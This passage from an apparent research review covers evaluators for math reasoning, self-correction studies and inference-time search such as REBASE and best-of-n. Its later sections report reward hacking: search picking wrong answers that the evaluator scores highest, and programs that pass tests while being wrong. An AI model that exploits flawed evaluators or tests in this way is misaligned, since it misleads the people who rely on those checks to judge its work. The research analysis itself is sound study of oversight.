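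These results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Lin and colleagues compared their models with untrained ones, while the 2025 study of MATH levels compared its models with ones trained on hard problems. Training on easy problems can help on hard ones and still help much less than training on hard problems would. The easy-to-hard paper's main claim is about evaluators, but none of the three studies tested a trained evaluator.

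### Later tests of evaluators

In the closest tests, evaluators must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the errors, for problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to mathematical olympiads. The table shows scores out of 100 that combine accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The figures for the last model come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025).

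| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

All four get worse as the problems get harder, but by very different amounts. The model trained on PRM800K learned only from human labels on MATH problems, yet it kept much more of its accuracy on olympiad problems than the Skywork model did. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found that human labels taught a model to locate errors much better than a larger set of automatic labels did. This is fairly good news for easy-to-hard supervision, since careful human labels on easier problems seem to generalize better to harder ones than automatic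 labels do. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a small PRM trained only on MATH beat a similar Skywork model on both olympiad sets, though the Skywork model scored only about 19 on each.

The decline is steeper on work by stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts spent over 500 hours checking the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker evaluators failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. GPT-5, prompted to act as a judge, scored 69.7, so a more capable evaluator could do the task.

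In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of harder problems from that of stronger generators. They prompted 15 general language models to judge one another's solutions. On harder problems, the judges rejected correct solutions more often but were not consistently worse at catching wrong ones. Stronger generators' mistakes were harder to catch. Sun and colleagues' evaluators and generators were close in size and started from the same family of base models. Supervising superhuman systems would be harder, because the generator would be far more capable than its evaluator.

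An evaluator that scores poorly at finding errors can still be useful for re-ranking. Weighted voting works as long as the right answer's total score is higher than that of each wrong answer, and Sun and colleagues deliberately measured their evaluators by the answers they helped select. Training a generator against the evaluator is more demanding because it can lead to reward hacking.

### Whether mathematics can stand in for alignment

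The easy-to-hard paper calls its method "scalable alignment", but it measures whether models solve mathematics and programming problems correctly. One objection is that the paper is therefore about making models more capable, because alignment also concerns what a system is trying to do. A model could solve every problem in MATH and still deceive its users, and failing at a problem it honestly tries to solve does not make a model misaligned.

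The best reply is that the two problems overlap. Developers who want a model to give honest advice on questions whose answers nobody can check need a training signal, and an evaluator that learned from checkable cases might supply it. Researchers can test that idea in mathematics because they know the answers they have withheld. But mathematics is also a favourable case, since the rules for a valid step stay the same as problems get harder. In medicine, treatments for a patient with several illnesses can conflict in ways that never come up in simple cases, so an evaluator trained on simple cases would have had no chance to learn how to weigh those conflicts.

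Even in mathematics, a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found errors in the steps of 3.5% of grade-school solutions with correct final answers, but in 51.8% of such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. Sun and colleagues scored MATH500 by final answers, so some of the solutions they counted as correct on hard problems probably contain faulty reasoning. This would matter more in a task where people rely on the argument as well as the conclusion.

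Evidence from other kinds of task is still scarce. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), research on rewards that need little human work remains concentrated in mathematics and code because outcomes there are easy to check. It also warns that majority voting cannot detect an error that all of a model's samples share. Weighted voting can correct a common mistake, as in the robot problem, but only if the evaluator does not make it too.

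Sun and colleagues named the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, as examples of the unsolved challenges they had in mind. Solutions to these problems are proofs rather than short final answers like those in MATH, and a computer can check a formal proof without a learned evaluator. The researchers listed their focus on reasoning tasks and on particular model sizes and datasets as limitations, and called for more research on the method's robustness.

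## Self-feedback and guided search at answer time

Developers can also improve a model's answers without training it further by having it do more work on each question. Self-Refine does this without an outside evaluator, while the group's later work on inference scaling uses a trained evaluator to guide the search for a solution.

### One model as writer, critic and editor

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses separate prompts to have the same model write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. Each prompt contains a few worked examples, and the sample feedback always identifies a specific fault and a concrete remedy. The revision prompt also includes earlier drafts and feedback, which should help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after at most four rounds, or sooner if the feedback calls for no more changes.

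In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $N$. Its first draft adds them one at a time. The model then comments that this is slow and that the formula $N(N+1)/2$ would be better, and rewrites the program to use it. When $N$ is one million, this replaces a million additions with one short calculation.

The researchers tried seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These are the scores for GPT-4:

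| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Rewriting a review to reverse its opinion | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code easier to read | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving math word problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average gain over all tasks and models was about 19 points, which the paper rounds to 20, but this average mixes different kinds of score. The two conversation scores are shares of a direct comparison, which the refined reply won about three times out of four. Two equally good replies would have scored 50 each, so the 49-point "gain" is a winning margin. Either GPT-4 or the authors judged such comparisons, and the authors did not know which method had produced which text.

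In mathematics, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points for all three models. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When the researchers let GPT-3.5 revise only its wrong answers, its accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. They also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code. In 94% of them, the feedback misidentified where the error was or suggested a bad fix. In only 6% did the model fail to carry out good advice.

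### The dispute over self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models could not improve their reasoning without outside information. Some earlier studies had reported large gains by using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 questions. The models could not identify which of their answers were wrong, so they also changed correct ones. Self-Refine probably avoided such losses in mathematics because the model rated nearly all of its answers as correct.

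Huang and colleagues also challenged one of Self-Refine's larger gains, on a task that gave the model 20 to 30 words to use. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly ask the model to use every word, but the feedback prompt told it to look for missing ones. ChatGPT's score rose from 44 to 67 with self-correction. With a clearer first prompt, a later version of the model scored 81.8 on its first draft, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. At least in this task, most of the benefit seems to have come from better instructions. They accepted that self-correction can improve style and safety, where a model is better at judging its own work.

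Some researchers disagreed, as the title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) shows. A more limited defence is that self-correction works when answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify. One round of revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, which could be chance.

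Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a simple formula for the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy before revision, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and $H$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy still fell by about one point because 89% of its original answers were right. Models that are already accurate therefore have little to gain from revision and much to lose. Across 29 open-weight models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading test and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

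A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. Li (2026) found in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its math errors, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, so its rate is based on about five corrections.

Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, often check their own work as they go, but this does not seem to have solved the problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer that eight such models reached in their reasoning with their final answer, and found that later reflection added little. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

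In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 34 models to improve their answers to 1,000 difficult questions, including law essays. They counted an answer as a success only if it met every item on a checklist. Over five turns, GPT-5's success rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 29.5% to 31.3% on its own, but reached 75.8% when the model could see the checklist. The researchers conclude that models can often fix faults but fail to find them. That is plausible, although a checklist based on a reference answer also reveals part of the content. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that self-criticism cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

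### Model size or more attempts

Revision also costs computation, which a developer could spend on a larger model or on more attempts by the same one. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, a paper later presented at ICLR 2025, asked how to get the lowest error rate from a fixed budget:

$$\min_{N,\,T,\,\mathcal{S}} E(N, T; \mathcal{S}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FLOPs}(N, T; \mathcal{S}) = C$$

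$E$ is the share of problems answered wrongly, $N$ is the model's size, $T$ is the number of tokens it generates, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the strategy, such as best-of-n or weighted voting. The budget $C$ counts arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A 34b model uses almost five times as many operations per token as a 7b model, so the smaller model can generate almost five times as many solutions within the same budget.

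With small computing budgets, many attempts by a small model beat a few by a large one. As the budget grew, the small models stopped improving and the larger ones overtook them. In tests with Llemma, the 7b model matched the 34b model's accuracy with about half the computation.

That saving is doubtful, because the reported compute figures appear to leave out the evaluator, a 34b PRM used in all the experiments. In the paper's figures, a solution from the 34b generator takes 4.8 times as much compute as one from the 7b generator, which is almost exactly the ratio of their sizes. Including the evaluator would reduce that ratio to about 1.7. Since the smaller model needed roughly 2.4 solutions for each one from the larger model, it would have used about one and a half times as much compute as the larger model. The setup also differs from supervising superhuman systems, because the evaluator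 was up to five times the size of the generator.

### How REBASE divides its budget

Best-of-n and weighted voting score only finished solutions, so the model uses as much computation on bad attempts as on good ones. Wu and colleagues' search method, REBASE ("reward balanced search"), uses the PRM's scores for partial solutions to decide which ones to continue.

To get four solutions, REBASE first samples four opening steps, and the PRM scores each of them. It then divides four continuations among them by the formula

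$$W_j = \mathrm{Round}\left(B \, \frac{e^{R_j / T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k / T_b}}\right)$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget, $R_j$ is the score of partial solution $j$ and $T_b$ controls how strongly the search favors high scores. With made-up scores and $T_b = 0.2$, the division looks like this:

| Partial solution | Score | Share of the four continuations | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.63 | 3 |
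| B | 0.7 | 0.97 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The model now writes three different second steps for A and one for B, and abandons C and D. The PRM scores the four new partial solutions, and the process repeats. Each time a solution is finished, the budget falls by one, until there are four finished solutions to vote on. With $T_b = 1$, each of the four openings would have received one continuation, much as in ordinary sampling.

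On MATH500, REBASE needed fewer solutions than plain sampling to reach a higher accuracy, with weighted voting in both cases:

| Generator | Plain sampling | REBASE | Generator's computation, REBASE relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256 solutions) | 45.0% (32 solutions) | 16% |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256 solutions) | 46.8% (32 solutions) | 15% |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64 solutions) | 49.2% (32 solutions) | 59% |

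Leaving out the evaluator matters less here because both methods used it and REBASE had fewer solutions to score. The two methods did about equally well on levels 1 and 2 of MATH, and REBASE's advantage came from levels 3 to 5.

Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in board-game programs, did worse than plain sampling at every budget. It estimates the value of a step by continuing the solution from there, often many times, and much of that text never becomes part of a final answer. It also left many solutions unfinished, so there were fewer votes to count.

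### Why voting levels off

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The right answer may win a majority vote by luck with a few samples, but the wrong answer wins almost every time with thousands. Wu and colleagues proved that the accuracy of majority voting approaches a fixed limit, the share of problems for which the right answer is the model's most likely one. The gap between accuracy and this limit shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

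Weighted voting has a limit too, but an evaluator can raise it. In the long run, the winner is the answer with the highest probability multiplied by the average score of its solutions. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If the right answer's solutions average 0.8 and the wrong one's 0.5, the right answer wins by 0.24 to 0.20. To go further, a developer has to improve the evaluator or change which solutions the model produces, as REBASE does.

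Yang also co-authored *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of how many samples these methods need. It shows that majority voting needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples and best-of-n only $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong answer. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that is roughly 400 samples against 20, ignoring constant factors. Voting needs enough samples to tell which of two similar frequencies is higher, whereas best-of-n only needs the right answer to appear once, assuming the evaluator always scores it highest. With Sun and colleagues' imperfect evaluators, weighted voting did better than best-of-n.

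The paper also proves that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can use an evaluator's scores to work out which of several built-in skills a task requires. In the experiment, small models had to copy or reverse a string depending on whether a logical formula had a solution. None got more than about 63% right alone, but the larger ones were almost perfect with feedback from a verifier. However, the task had only two sensible outputs, so a model told that its first attempt was wrong could switch to the other. The experiment shows that models can use reliable feedback, which Huang, Chen and colleagues had not disputed.

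### When more search finds better-looking mistakes

If one solution in a thousand is wrong but gets the evaluator's highest score, the chance of drawing at least one such solution is 1% with ten samples and 63% with a thousand. When one is drawn, best-of-n will tend to choose it, which is a form of reward hacking that can occur without training.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured the effect in models that control robots, using evaluators with several kinds of error. In one group of tasks, which the researchers selected because it showed the effect strongly, raising the number of candidate actions from 30 to 75 cut the share of tasks completed safely from 82% to 70%. Over all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the gain achieved with a perfect evaluator, which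 reached 49.8%.

Whether more samples help or hurt depends on the highest scores that right and wrong answers can reach. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Its method beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples on datasets with reward hacking.

Searches that score partial solutions can also drop a correct one too early. In the REBASE example, solution C gets no continuations, so the search misses the right answer if C was the only correct start. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that such searches beat repeated sampling with few samples but lost their advantage as the number grew. The problem was worse on harder and less familiar questions. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on hard problems, perhaps because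 they tested REBASE on MATH with an evaluator trained on similar problems.

Even tests that run a program can accept wrong answers. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. However often the model tries again, only 80% of the programs that pass will be correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach. When they counted the harm done by wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often fewer than 10. Weaker models also produced more of these false passes on two standard coding benchmarks, so extra attempts could not make them as accurate as a sufficiently strong model's first try.
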